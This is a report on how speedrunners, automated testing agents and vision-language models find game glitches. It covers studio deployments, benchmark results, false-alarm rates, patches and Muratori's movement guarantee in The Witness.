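In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, a study from Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt (2026) searched for bugs with agents that use language models instead of reinforcement learning. The best agent found 31 of 48 planted bugs (65%), plus 11 that nobody had planted. Maniar and Banatt leave those 11 out of the percentage because they don't know the total number of unintended bugs.

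A high score on planted bugs can be misleading, because researchers can plant only errors they have thought of. They are also likely to choose errors that a short experiment can detect. A missing wall segment is easy to make and recognise, but the missing limit on backward speed in *Super Mario 64* has no visible effect until a player combines it with a staircase or a lift.

Gordillo and colleagues planted several bugs in their map, including a missing piece of wall, but their agents also found some that the researchers had made by accident:

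- Agents got stuck between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky and out of the map.
- The slope of a wall at one corner let agents climb onto a platform without taking the lift.
- Agents fell into a gap between two platforms and couldn't get out.

The first find is the closest in these studies to a speedrunner's glitch. The engine was probably separating overlapping objects, as it does when it pushes Mario out of a wall. The researchers fixed the problem by closing the gap between the objects, but they did not change how the engine responds to trapped characters.

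Nobody had planted these bugs, but the map was a new one built for research. Speedrunners find glitches in games that a studio has already tested, presumably removing the easier errors. The *NHL 26* exploits came from a commercial game, but it was still in development, and human testers had already found six of them.

### From research to production

Large studios have a strong reason to automate testing. Testing the 601 features of *Battlefield V* by hand would have taken about half a million hours, or 300 working years. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes how EA added learning agents to its existing system of scripted bots for *Battlefield 2042* and a new version of *Dead Space*. The agents took over only the movement that was hardest to script, which was flying helicopters in *Battlefield*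 and moving without gravity in *Dead Space*. Scripts still determined where the bots went and what they did there.

The reward in this project discouraged shortcuts. Agents earned more for staying close to the straight line between consecutive waypoints, because their job was to get the test bots to every part of the map. The paper gives no count of bugs found this way, so it is evidence that studios can use such agents in production, but little evidence of how well the agents find exploits there.

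Gillberg and colleagues describe several obstacles:

- **The game keeps changing.** They consider it virtually impossible to train agents directly in the code that developers are working on. They recommend starting from the most stable version available, and expect to retrain the agents as the game changes. Recorded human demonstrations also become outdated.
- **Games run slowly.** *Battlefield 2042* is a multiplayer game, so the team could put many agents into each copy and train 250 at once on five servers. In *Dead Space*, a single-player game, they managed seven.
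- **Decisions have to be fast.** EA's automated tests allow less than 100 microseconds per decision, which limits the size of the network. The team also avoided images, since drawing a separate view for each of 250 helicopters would have taken too much computing power.
- **Rewards are hard to design.** If a helicopter loses reward for hitting the ground but has no measurement of its height, the penalty looks random and disrupts training.
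- **Studios lack specialists.** Most game developers don't have the expertise to write good reward functions. When an agent gets stuck, they also have no easy way to tell why.

The team also ran the game faster than normal to save time, but parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training. Gillberg and colleagues warn that physics engines tend to fail at higher speeds, particularly when checking for collisions. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit errors that players will never encounter, and a tester could waste time investigating them.

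Bugs can prevent an agent from learning. Ariyurek and colleagues found that some of the bugs they planted let agents leave the grid, which disrupted training, so they added a penalty for exploring outside it. The penalty kept training stable but discouraged agents from investigating the area speedrunners call out of bounds.

The Chinese company Tencent ran into the same difficulty. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, Celemin (2025) explains that a fault lasting a single frame can affect the whole learning process, but disturbs a trained agent only while it lasts. He therefore uses agents trained beforehand in controlled environments, and a separate search program sends them to parts of the level they have rarely visited.

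An agent trained in a clean level has learned to steer around walls, so it is less likely to walk into one that isn't solid. Celemin's system compensates for this by making the agent act at random more often in places it hasn't explored much. He tested it with a "ghost wall", a planted obstacle that was visible but not solid. Agents passed through the wall many more times with the random actions than without them. The random actions raised coverage only slightly, from 2.43 to 2.52 times that of a simple baseline. Most of the gain in coverage came from choosing better destinations.

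In 2025, Celemin wrote that Tencent was working to use the system in a big-budget game. Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues at Ubisoft and two Canadian institutions argue in *CA2* (2026) that visiting every state of a game doesn't guarantee running all of its code, since different actions in the same state can call different functions. They instead trained agents on recordings of human testers to reach a chosen function. The agents did this more successfully when given information about which functions the game was running. The researchers tested them in two small open-source environments, with 24 and 94 target functions, but not in a commercial Ubisoft game.

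Among companies that have published their work, EA has gone furthest in using learning agents in production. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that these agents have tested releases in the *Battlefield* series, and that a growing number of companies use machine learning for testing.

Training time is still a constraint. EA's researchers used reinforcement learning to position the goalkeeper in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. Five copies of the game on one machine produced only about 120 training samples per second, compared with thousands in typical research environments. By reusing old data and having the agent practise selected situations, the researchers cut training from up to four days to about 12 hours, so developers could start it in the evening and have a new goalkeeper the next day.

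If someone finds a way to exploit this goalkeeper, the researchers can retrain it on that situation in two to four hours. But each repair increases the risk that the network will forget something it learned earlier.

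## Telling a bug from normal play, and what language models add

The learning agents in *NHL 26* found exploits because the researchers could count goals, but most glitches don't change anything that is being counted. A program may walk through a wall thousands of times, but the developers learn nothing from it unless a person or a software check notices that the wall should have been solid. Software testers call whatever makes that judgement a test oracle. In *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, a study from Sony, Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) point out that agents that explore a game widely don't by themselves detect its bugs.

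### What a tester can check

The simplest oracle is a crash. Programmers can also add assertions, which are conditions that should always hold. If one fails, the program stops or prints a warning, as *Quake* did when a monster appeared partly inside a wall. Crashes are hard to dispute, but most physics glitches don't cause one, because developers write games to keep running. Backwards long jumps crash *Super Mario 64* only long after Mario can pass through walls. Whether a glitch causes a crash can also depend on the machine. Entering a parallel universe usually crashed a real Nintendo 64 but not the emulators, so a tester watching for crashes on an emulator would have missed the glitch.

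A studio can also check physical rules in code, such as that solid bodies never overlap or that speeds stay below a limit. Celemin and colleagues added an overlap check to the open-source game engine Godot. Their shader, a small program that helps compute the picture, marks the boundary wherever two objects visibly intersect. It also marks overlaps too small for players to notice, so the researchers filtered out trivial cases and set a minimum area. *Super Mario Bros.* would need a similar tolerance, since Mario normally sinks slightly into a wall before the game pushes him out.

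Some glitches don't break the overlap rule. Above 400 units per frame, Mario can skip past a wall without overlapping it at any tested position. In *The Wind Waker*, Link also doesn't break the rule when he crosses a bridge whose barrier failed to load.

A speed rule would detect the fast Mario only if it also limited backward speed, which the original programmers did not do. Someone who thinks of Mario as running forwards might check only that his speed is at most 48, and a speed of −5,000 would pass. Limiting the absolute value of his speed would work, with exceptions for cannons and wind.

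Testers can also compare a player's position with the designers' map of reachable places, as Lu, Georgescu and Verwey did with the navigation mesh. This method finds a player on a roof or under the floor, but not one who reaches a permitted place too early. For example, such a map would include the castle basement in *Super Mario 64* whether or not Mario has the key. Sestini and colleagues compared whole routes with recordings of intended play, which can reveal a shortcut between two permitted places. However, they examined only routes that ended at a goal, so they would have missed glitches on routes that did not reach one.

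An unexpectedly high reward can reveal an exploit, but not a glitch that earns no reward, such as the platform that rises 13 units an hour on the Wii.

The remaining option, having a person or a model watch the footage, is the most flexible oracle because nobody has to write a rule beforehand. But footage doesn't show hidden variables, such as the destination of a pipe in *Super Mario Bros.*, and some errors are too small to see. For example, one frame of perfect air strafing in *Quake* raises the player's speed from 320 to 321.4.

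The viewer also has to know the game. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boat flying through the sky, which is a physics failure in one game and normal in another.

### Saved time and harm to players

Speedrunners and studios may agree that something is a glitch but disagree about whether it matters. Cook and colleagues note that game testing is mostly concerned with errors that affect playability or enjoyment, and that a glitch useful to speedrunners may be unimportant by that standard. For example, a studio has little reason to care about a trick at the corner of a clock that saves one frame and works only within a narrow range of speeds.

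Speedrunners judge a glitch mainly by the time it saves, so most bugs don't interest them. If the wrong music plays after Mario gets off a turtle shell, for example, the run is no shorter. Their records are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a game contains, but a much better one to which errors let a player get past an obstacle.

It is also hard for a program to measure how much time a glitch saves. Cook and colleagues note that players often find a glitch by accident before anyone sees a use for it. The squish cancel in *Super Mario 64* came from an attempt to save a button press in one level, and later saved five seconds in a run through other levels. Players of *Super Mario Bros.* thought many tricks required tools, until people learned to perform some of them or found easier ways to trigger them. To find useful glitches, a program would need to search for routes that use each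 one and estimate whether a human could perform it.

Cook and colleagues suggest competitions in which programs look for a set of known glitches or try to bypass a chosen part of a game. They warn that known glitches may not test whether a program can find an entirely new kind of glitch. Planted bugs have the same weakness.

### Showing the footage to a model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it could in principle replace the person watching. Early results were poor. *VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model scored 57.2% on GlitchBench, a collection of 923 screenshots published in 2024. The paper's own benchmark covers nine testing tasks, including detecting glitches in images from Steam, a game store, and in videos from Reddit and YouTube.

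Cao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *PhysGame*, had also used videos from Reddit, mostly from a forum where players post strange physics. They told each model that the video contained a glitch and asked it to choose the description that fit. GPT-4o chose correctly 56.1% of the time overall, but only 43.6% when the glitch concerned velocity. The researchers' own model did slightly better overall after training on 140,057 questions and answers, most of them about glitches.

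Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026), in *RefGlitch-Bench*, deliberately created glitches in a Godot demonstration game, as Celemin and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues returned to the Reddit forum for a harder task, in which a model must find any glitches in a video without help. They score models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the glitches and raises few false alarms.

| Study | Material | Task | Best score |
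|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 880 videos | Choose the right description from four | 59.5% (guessing gives 25%) |
| Taesiri and colleagues | 1,000 images and 1,000 videos, about half with glitches | Decide whether there is a glitch | 82.8% for images, 78.1% for videos |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5,238 videos from 120 games | Describe each glitch and say when it happens | F1 of 26.0% for a model without extra tools |
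| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 frames, half with glitches | Decide whether there is a glitch | 67% from the frame alone, 77% with a normal frame to compare |
| Celemin and colleagues | 1,000 frames, half with clipping | Decide whether there is clipping | 74.5% |

The tasks differ too much for these scores to show a trend. Celemin and colleagues tested the most recent models in the table's studies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash. Stronger models have come out since, so the table probably understates what current models can do. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 playing and building games.

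The main results of *PhysGame*, *VideoGameQA-Bench* and *RefGlitch-Bench* include no human scores to compare with the models' scores. Celemin and colleagues recommend adding a human score because even human testers find some of their frames hard to judge. The glitches in the Reddit videos are probably easier to spot than average, since players tend to post ones that look startling.

### Rare glitches and false alarms

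In most of these tests, half of the material contains a glitch. In real play, glitches are much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. GPT-4o flagged 417 of 499 images with glitches (83.6%), but also 89 of 500 without (17.8%). Taesiri and colleagues calculate what would happen if only 5% of gameplay sessions contained a glitch. Out of 1,000 sessions, 50 would contain one and the model would flag 42 of them. It would also flag 169 of the 950 normal sessions. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is then

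42 / (42 + 169) ≈ 20%,

or about four false alarms for every real glitch. (The paper says five, but its own figures give four.) If one frame in 1,000 contained a glitch, the same error rates would give more than 200 false alarms for each one the model found.

A model with lower accuracy can therefore be more useful. OpenAI's o3 scored only 73.7% on the same images because it missed half of the glitches, but it flagged just 16 of the 500 normal ones. If 50 of 1,000 images had glitches, it would find 25 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, far fewer per glitch found than GPT-4o would. Taesiri and colleagues think a model could work unsupervised if it found 95% of glitches and flagged at most 0.5% of normal images, but none of the models they tested came close.

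The false alarms tend to occur when objects are close together. In one image that the annotators considered normal, several models reported soldiers passing through their bunk beds. Celemin and colleagues tested this weakness by sending an agent around a level while randomly switching off the collision shapes of some objects. They sorted 1,000 of the normal frames into easy ones, such as those with the character standing in the open, and hard ones, such as those with the character close to a wall. Gemini found 82% of the clipping, and by the paper's figures it wrongly flagged 12% of the easy frames and 61% of the hard ones. The models seem to treat closeness as contact because they judge depth poorly. This is a particular problem for automated testing, since an agent looking for holes spends much of its time pressed against walls.

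The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.5 found 74% of the clipping when asked to look for any visual anomaly, but only 26% when the question included background and examples. Celemin and colleagues conclude that such models are best used as a first filter, with people or other software checking what they flag. Their labels came from the shader, which has direct access to depth. A studio that can modify its engine may therefore detect glitches better with a check in code, at least for clipping.

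Results on real footage were similar. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) had models check 19,738 frames from 41 hours of gameplay for bugs. Accuracy was 72% and precision was 50%, so half of the alarms were false.

Models do better when a person has already acted as the oracle by identifying and reporting the bug. In *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model the written report and the developer's video from a popular shooting game, and asked it for the frame that showed the bug. The F1 score was 0.79 overall and 0.86 for physics and collision bugs.

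### Comparing frames and following events

Some errors are obvious only when compared with a normal frame. Yu and colleagues removed an arm from a robot, and GPT-5 did not detect the error until they also gave it an earlier frame showing both arms. Across all the glitches, a well-chosen comparison frame raised the share GPT-5 found from 34% to 64% and barely changed its precision. The share Gemini 3 Flash found rose from 61% to 98%, but its accuracy fell because it flagged harmless differences as glitches.

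People chose those comparison frames by hand. In an automatic version, the program uses the last frame that the model judged to be normal, so one mistake can lead to others. In a trial on real gameplay, a third of the comparison frames contained glitches, and the system flagged 71% of normal frames overall. A comparison also can't help with an error present from the start, such as a wall that was never solid, because it looks the same in every frame.

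Many of the glitches speedrunners use look normal in any single frame. A picture of Mario in the castle basement looks fine unless the viewer knows he got there without the key. Models are weak at following sequences of events. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), a study that isn't about games, models reliably noticed anomalies in individual frames but struggled when the order of events was wrong. People judged the order almost perfectly.

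Taesiri and colleagues gave most models one frame per second of video. In a sample they checked, 95% of the glitches were still visible at that rate, but it can miss brief ones, such as a character passing through a wall in a single frame. They also planted glitches in 100 clips of 50 seconds and asked when each one began. GPT-4.1 reported a glitch in 72 of the clips but placed only 19 of those (26%) within five seconds of the right moment. Random guessing would get about 19% right if the glitches were spread evenly through the clips. Some of the model's correct answers were probably lucky, because a clip can contain a real glitch while the model reports a different one that isn't there.

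Zheng and colleagues built a system called GLIDE to address these problems. It works in three main steps:

1. A model scans short groups of frames, marks suspicious ones and summarises what is happening. The summaries form a description of the whole scene.
2. For each suspicious event, the system compares the case for a glitch with possible explanations from normal play, such as a scripted animation.
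3. It joins sightings of the same glitch at different times into one report.

GLIDE raised the average F1 score of six openly available models from 14.5% to 36.1%. This supports the idea that the models fail partly because they lack knowledge of the game, though even with GLIDE they fail more often than they succeed.

### Language models that play

A language-model agent, such as those from Riot Games in the previous section, can both trigger a glitch and judge it. *AstraGame* describes a tester used at WeChat, which runs one of the world's largest platforms for small games. Using one large vision-language model for everything was too slow and expensive, so the tester divides the work between small specialised models and large ones.

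Such agents need to work out how a game is supposed to behave. Luo and colleagues mention ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. This skill would help a tester, but an agent that learns the rules only from what the game does may conclude that a hole in a wall is intended. To call it a bug, the agent needs some other source of expectations, such as the look of the wall, experience of similar games or a description from the designers.

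The designers' description is easiest to provide when a model also builds the game. Luo and colleagues describe Play2Code, in which one program writes a browser game and another plays it. The player's observations guide the next revision. Luo and colleagues consider the evidence on automated testing less well established than the evidence on game playing, where a score or a win shows whether the player succeeded.

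### Models that read the code

A model can also look for errors without playing. In July 2026, Glenn Fiedler, a game networking expert, used Claude Fable 5 to review his open-source networking libraries, which many games rely on. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* that Fiedler had been a hardcore sceptic of AI and had thought the ten-year-old code completely secure. He worked through the night and over the following days to repair what the model had found. He now warns other game programmers to check their own code because AI can expose such flaws.

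Fiedler's case is good evidence that models can find errors an expert has missed for years, but those errors were security flaws in network code. No program should let a stranger on the network take control of it, so a model can recognise such a flaw without knowing much about the game. A movement glitch, however, is an error only if it departs from what the designers wanted.

Some movement errors still leave a trace that a reader of the code could spot. The long-jump code in *Super Mario 64* limits forward speed but not backward speed, and the catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for a range check without a minimum. It is harder to see that the omission matters, because the reader would also have to find the separate code for drag in the air, calculate that drag cancels the gain unless Mario lands early, and notice that a staircase makes him land early. A model that could also run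 the game could test the idea by sending inputs, and in a deterministic game anyone could replay those inputs to confirm the result.

Other glitches can't be found by reading the game's code alone. Many of the invisible walls in *Super Mario 64* come from small gaps in the level data. The rising platform depends on how the Wii's emulator rounds numbers.

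## What happens when developers repair or rebuild an engine

Nintendo removed the backwards long jump about a year after it released *Super Mario 64*. The Shindou edition, a Japanese re-release from July 1997, added a limit on backward speed. In the source code that fans have reconstructed, landing from a long jump sets any backward speed to zero, so the next jump has no backward speed to multiply.

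### Repairs to a single rule

In 2020 Nintendo used the Shindou edition again for *Super Mario 3D All-Stars*, a collection for its Switch console. GoNintendo's *Super Mario 3D All-Stars' version of Super Mario 64 fixes the backwards* reports that Mario can still build up enormous speed there by repeatedly kicking off walls in one part of the castle. This takes much more patience and skill than the old trick, but it also gets him through the castle. Since the collection runs the Shindou edition, the wall kicks should work in the 1997 release too. The repair also did not change the rule for air drag, so Mario still gains 0.15 units per frame while he flies forward above the cap.

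Nintendo had removed one way of gaining speed, but the game still checks for walls at only four points per frame. A player who reaches 400 units per frame another way can still pass through a wall. Checking more points along Mario's path would have made the walls solid at higher speeds, but it would have taken more processing time.

Something similar happened with *The Wind Waker*. In the original, players could cross the sea in seconds with a glitch called super swimming, in which Link gains unlimited speed by treading water. The same trips could take up to five minutes by boat. *The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) recounts that speedrunners went to a shop demonstration of the 2013 remake to see whether the glitch still worked, and one of them crashed the demo by performing it. The finished remake didn't have the glitch, though nobody outside Nintendo knows whether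 the visit influenced that. But the remake had a new speed glitch, the item slide that took Link through the barrier in front of Ganon's Tower.

A small repair can leave other copies of the same mistake in place. Four Island (2025), a speedrunner's blog, describes an example from *The Witness*, the puzzle game for which Casey Muratori wrote his Walk Monster tool. The developers had copied a puzzle from a vault door to use elsewhere but forgot to clear the setting for what happens when somebody solves it, so solving the copy opened the vault. They fixed this in February 2016, the month after the game's release. In 2023 players found another leftover setting, which connected a puzzle under the mountain to one on a different island, and the developers have never fixed it. In normal play nobody reaches the puzzle under the mountain before the other one, and players noticed the connection only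 because a modified version of the game let them in early.

Another patch to *The Witness* limited the wrong thing, as the speed caps did. A new setting let players choose a field of view between 60 and 120 degrees, and eleven days later the developers raised the minimum to 80. A narrow view helps speedrunners because it makes distant puzzles look larger. But the new minimum applied only to the slider. The game accepts any value in an old save file and carries it over into new games, so players could still use 60 degrees until the speedrunning community banned it.

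### A fix that its testers should have attacked

Valve's 2007 change to *Half-Life 2* stopped the old form of bunny hopping, but the new code also contained errors. A tester who replayed the old exploit could reasonably have marked the bug as fixed.

A slightly wider test would have found them. Suppose that a tester starts above the limit and jumps once with each combination of three key states (forward, back or neither) and three directions of view (along the motion, against it or sideways). By the rules given earlier in the report, the player slows down in only three of the nine cases:

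| Direction of view | Forward key | No key | Back key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the motion | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Against the motion | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Sideways | Faster | Faster | Faster |

Players found the error without testing for it systematically. Hlook came across it while building levels for *Portal*, another game on the same engine, and Spider-Waffle found it while hopping around during a boss fight. Both moved in ways the fix didn't account for. SourceRuns describes the resulting technique as significantly faster than the one Valve had removed.

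Testing a fix therefore requires replaying the old exploit and having someone search again for any way to go faster. The *NHL 26* researchers warned that the old weakness may remain even if the replay fails.

### The *Ocarina of Time* remake

Developers who rebuild a game can avoid repeating old errors, but players may still find new ones. Nintendo released a remake of *Ocarina of Time* in early November 2026, and players were posting new glitches by the first weekend. *Speedrunners Are Already Breaking The Legend Of Zelda* (Kotzer, 2026) describes several of them.

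At least one old trick appears to work in the remake: the Hookshot Jump, in which Link uses his grappling hook to get on top of buildings. Nintendo may have reused the code behind it, or may have rebuilt the hook to behave as players remembered, which brought the trick back.

Other glitches come from things that Link couldn't do in 1998. The remake adds a jump button and lets Link step into open treasure chests. If his feet are inside a chest at the right angle, the game throws him into the air, and a bomb in the chest seems to help. The engine is probably pushing two overlapping objects apart, which also launches trapped characters in other engines. Players also found that switching items in mid-air keeps Link floating. The player ORCinfo reported that, with practice, Link can jump endlessly without landing.

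These tricks matter most when they let players change the order of the game. Link travels between childhood and adulthood, and players can now finish the Shadow Temple as child Link, although it is meant for adult Link. Finishing it automatically turns him into an adult. When Kotzer wrote, players still had to get past one more obstacle before they could use this in a speedrun, but they expected it to save a lot of time.

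The remake's first days can't show whether it has more errors than the original, which players have searched for 28 years. Runners also knew to check menus and inventories first, because earlier *Zelda* games had glitches involving them. The new glitches do show how adding a single ability can create errors, because a jump has to work with every chest, item and wall in the game.

### How movement works in *The Witness*

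Muratori tried to rule out a whole class of errors at once. He writes in *Killing the Walk Monster* (2018) that the game shipped with "real-time, precomputation-free, provably robust player movement". "Precomputation-free" means the game works out where the player can walk as it runs, without a map prepared in advance.

Muratori had explained in 2012 that players should never get stuck on an edge, fall through the floor, or walk down a hill that they can't walk back up. He wanted this partly because such faults remind players that they are sitting at a computer, and partly because a trapped player might have to go back to a very old save.

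Many engines work out when a moving character will hit something, stop it there, and then decide what to do with the rest of the movement. Handmade Hero's *Geometric vs. Temporal Movement Search*, one of Muratori's programming lessons, calls this searching in time and contrasts it with searching in position, the approach of *The Witness*. A programmer in the forum thread *The Witness-style Movement Code* pieced together how the second method works:

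1. The engine takes the point that the player would reach if nothing were in the way.
2. Starting from the player's current position, it spreads outwards over walkable ground, stopping at obstacles. This is a flood fill, like the one in a paint program, and it probably covers only a small area around the intended move.
3. It moves the player to whichever point in the filled area is closest to the intended one.

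The flood fill is necessary because the closest walkable point might be on the other side of a wall. Muratori replied in the thread that he hadn't yet documented the algorithm, and he neither confirmed nor corrected these details. In a later post, he wrote that Marching Cubes played "an integral role". Marching Cubes is a standard method for building a surface from a grid by checking which corners of each cell lie inside an object. The game may use it to trace the edge of the walkable area.

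If the reconstruction is right, the engine guarantees that the player never leaves the set of points that the game counts as walkable. The player starts in this set, and in each frame the engine moves the player only to a point in it that the fill has connected to the current position. If the set stays the same, the player can also always walk back, because a path that connects two points works in both directions.

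The engine never pushes the player out of a wall, so it can't push in the wrong direction. Moving fast doesn't get the player through a wall either, as long as the fill never steps over a thin obstacle. In *Super Mario 64*, by contrast, walls reliably stop the player only below a certain speed.

But the argument assumes that W is correct and doesn't change. The engine calculates W from the collision geometry, so if an artist leaves a walkable surface in the wrong place, an engine that works correctly will still let players walk on it. Players are guaranteed a way back only while W stays the same, and *The Witness* has doors, lifts, bridges and a boat that can change it.

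Muratori also had an easier problem than most developers, because players of *The Witness* can't jump. He thought a similar approach could support jumping but would be more complicated.

### Breaking the guarantee or going around it

On the first day, players found they could accidentally step off the boat near Symmetry Island. The invisible surface outside the level was too close in height to the floor of the boat, so the game treated the two as connected. If the boat was moving, it left without the player, who had to start a new game. The developers corrected the geometry on January 28, two days after release.

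This glitch defeated Muratori's purpose by trapping players, but it didn't violate the guarantee. The surface was in W by mistake, and the movement code handled it as designed. A player who stopped the boat first could step off, explore about a quarter of the island's coast from outside, and step back on. The way back disappeared only when the boat moved and W changed.

Players also found a gap beside a wooden piling in the Keep, an area with a puzzle that requires walking across pressure plates in a certain pattern. The piling was supposed to make players solve the puzzle twice to complete everything in the game. Squeezing past it let them solve the puzzle only once, which saved about 30 seconds. The developers closed the gap in April 2016. Four Island suspects a collision error there. If the error was in the shape of the piling, which seems likely for a fault in one spot, the trick also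 bypassed the guarantee.

A few other ways out of bounds are known, and one of them could be a real violation. Walls in *The Witness* are solid from both sides, so most players who get out can't get back in. According to the proof, players shouldn't get stuck outside unless something in the level has moved or they got out other than by walking. Four Island doesn't explain how these escapes work. It also mentions FOV clipping, a later technique that restored the shortcut at the piling and allowed several others, but leaves the explanation to another post. Without these explanations, we can't tell whether any of the tricks breaks the movement algorithm.

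In another case, players used a developer mode to turn the guarantee off. Pressing Shift and the full stop together opened this mode, which had a key for flying through walls. The developers removed the key combination on February 4, 2016, but left the flying code in the game, and a modified version of the game can still use it.

The Jungle Wall Skip is a clearer case of going around. When the player solves a certain puzzle, a metal plate springs up to form a wall, and the player has to walk a long way round to the other side. At a charity marathon in 2016, the speedrunner FearfulFerret told the audience that nobody could be on the far side when the wall rose. In December 2017 the developers made players accelerate faster and let them slide to a stop when they start a puzzle. Less than a month later, a player called Tedder got across before the wall rose. The trick saves about 20 seconds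 and breaks no rule of movement, because the ground is still open when the player crosses it.

Players had assumed that the skip was impossible in older versions because starting a puzzle stopped the player. In 2021 a runner called Ezra3 did it in an older version. The game had stopped applying the player's momentum during the puzzle without resetting it to zero. The momentum fell quickly, but a player who solved the puzzle almost instantly kept enough to get across.

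Another major shortcut is solving puzzles from far away. To solve a puzzle, the player stands still and moves a cursor over the screen, and the cursor works on almost any puzzle in view, at any distance. Speedrunners were using this within a week of release. Walls normally block the cursor, but Four Island's *Solving Puzzles Through Walls, and the No-Wizzies Snipe* explains how players discovered in 2021 that some walls don't. The player has to be far from the nearest solid object and use the low or medium setting for geometry detail, probably because the game simplifies distant objects to save processing time.

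Hatkirby, who writes the blog, found that players could open two doors leading to the game's final challenge this way, one of them from 222 metres away. Players normally have to activate 11 lasers to reach the challenge. Hatkirby completed it without activating any, less than eight minutes after starting a new game.

The movement guarantee held throughout that run, since the player walked only on walkable ground and through open doors. A perfect map of where the player could go with the doors shut would not have shown the shortcut, because the error was in the rule for what the cursor could reach.

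None of the glitches with a known mechanism clearly broke the guarantee, although some of the escapes remain unexplained. According to Four Island, speedrunners played the game almost without glitches for many years. This is a much better result than the local patches achieved, but players got around the guarantee through the level data, moving parts, timing and the cursor.

### Why developers leave glitches in

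Old games often keep their glitches because developers had no way to change a cartridge after selling it. Nintendo could correct *Super Mario 64* only by releasing a new edition. Developers can patch modern games, and Scully-Blaker found that they usually try to remove glitches that speedrunners use. He suggests that a large company may see a widely watched glitch as a sign of poor work, or as something that spoils the experience it designed.

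Gears for Breakfast, the small studio that made *A Hat in Time* (2017), gave an early version to the speedrunner Narcissa Wright in 2013 and fixed every bug that anyone reported before release. After release, it left an exploit alone if speedrunners valued it and ordinary players were unlikely to run into it, for example because it needed a strange combination of buttons. It still fixed glitches that might happen by accident.

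Developers also have to weigh the risk that a repair will cause something worse. An April 2016 fix to *The Witness* removed a shortcut that depended on loading a saved game mid-puzzle. It also made the largest skip in the game easier and faster, because the old bug had interfered with it.

A glitch that has survived for years may be easy to fix. *Half-Life 2* still has accelerated hopping, but *Garry's Mod*, which uses the same engine, removed the backwards version on October 10, 2016, exactly nine years after it first appeared. The iPhone and iPad version of *The Witness* prevents the Jungle Wall Skip by slowing the player down while the wall rises. Three months after releasing that version, the developers released an update for computers that made the skip practical and did not include the slowdown.

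## How complete the search for glitches becomes

The program on a cartridge never changes, so a glitch that players find in an old game today has been there since the game's release, and everyone who played the game missed it for all that time.

Two of the longest delays in finding a glitch come from the first two *Super Mario Bros.* games. In March 2025 players discovered a new way to crash *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel from 1986, and used it to make the game run code of their choice. The game was almost 39 years old by then, according to *Mario's Next ACE*, a newsletter on Speedrun.com. Kotaku traces a similar find in the original game to a player whose copy of *The Lost Levels* crashed. Speedrunners saw the footage, wondered whether the first game had a related fault, and after a lot of guesswork found one that lets a player skip to the ending, though so far the trick is too precise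 for a human to perform.

| Glitch | Game released | Glitch found | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping off the boat, *The Witness* | January 26, 2016 | January 26, 2016 | Same day | Four Island |
| Accelerated hopping, *Half-Life 2* in *The Orange Box* | October 10, 2007 | October 10 to 17, 2007 | Up to a week | SourceRuns |
| Endless jumping in mid-air, *Ocarina of Time* remake | Early November 2026 | By November 8, 2026 | Days | Kotzer |
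| Barrier Skip, *The Wind Waker HD* | 2013 | August 2016 | About 3 years | Zelda Dungeon |
| Solving puzzles through walls, *The Witness* | January 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years | Four Island |
| Barrier Skip, *The Wind Waker* (GameCube) | 2002 | July 2019 | About 17 years | rawmeatcowboy |
| Moat door route, *Super Mario 64* | 1996 | 2015 | About 19 years | TASVideos |
| Moving a lift out of bounds, *Super Mario 64* | 1996 | September 2023 | About 27 years | GamesRadar+ |
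| Crash that allows code execution, *The Lost Levels* | 1986 | March 2025 | Almost 39 years | *Mario's Next ACE* |
| Code execution, *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | By 2026 | About 40 years | Kotaku |

These glitches are the ones with reliable dates rather than a random sample, and a glitch found 40 years after a game's release gets more attention than one found after four. Newer games also haven't been out long enough for a glitch to be found decades after release.

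Each late find proves that the earlier search was incomplete. When *Super Mario Bros.* turned 30, the code that lets players skip to the ending was already in the game, but players had not yet found the skip.

A long period without new finds is weak evidence that no glitches remain, because people may have stopped looking or kept looking in the same places. GamesRadar's *Metal Gear Solid streamer stumbles upon game-changing glitch, speedrunners lose their minds* describes Boba, a streamer who was casually playing the 1998 game. She backed into a locked door as guards closed in and started shooting, and she ended up on the other side. The skip saves about two minutes. Speedrunners try not to get cornered and shot, so even many speedruns could have missed it.

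### How quickly records improve

Record times are public and dated, so they give another measure of progress. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, took the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com and kept the 25 categories that had at least 50 world records by October 2022. This gave them 1,731 records. If R(t) is the time of the t-th record in a category, their formula for the next improvement is

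ln(R(t) / R(t+1)) = A · t^β · (a random factor).

For small improvements, the left side is close to the fraction of time saved. A and β differ between categories, but typical values for the first 50 records are A = 0.083 and β = −0.93. With these values, the second record is about 8% faster than the first, the eleventh about 1% faster than the tenth, and the 51st 0.2% faster than the 50th. The random factor is large, and 95% of improvements fall between about one-seventh of these sizes and seven times them.

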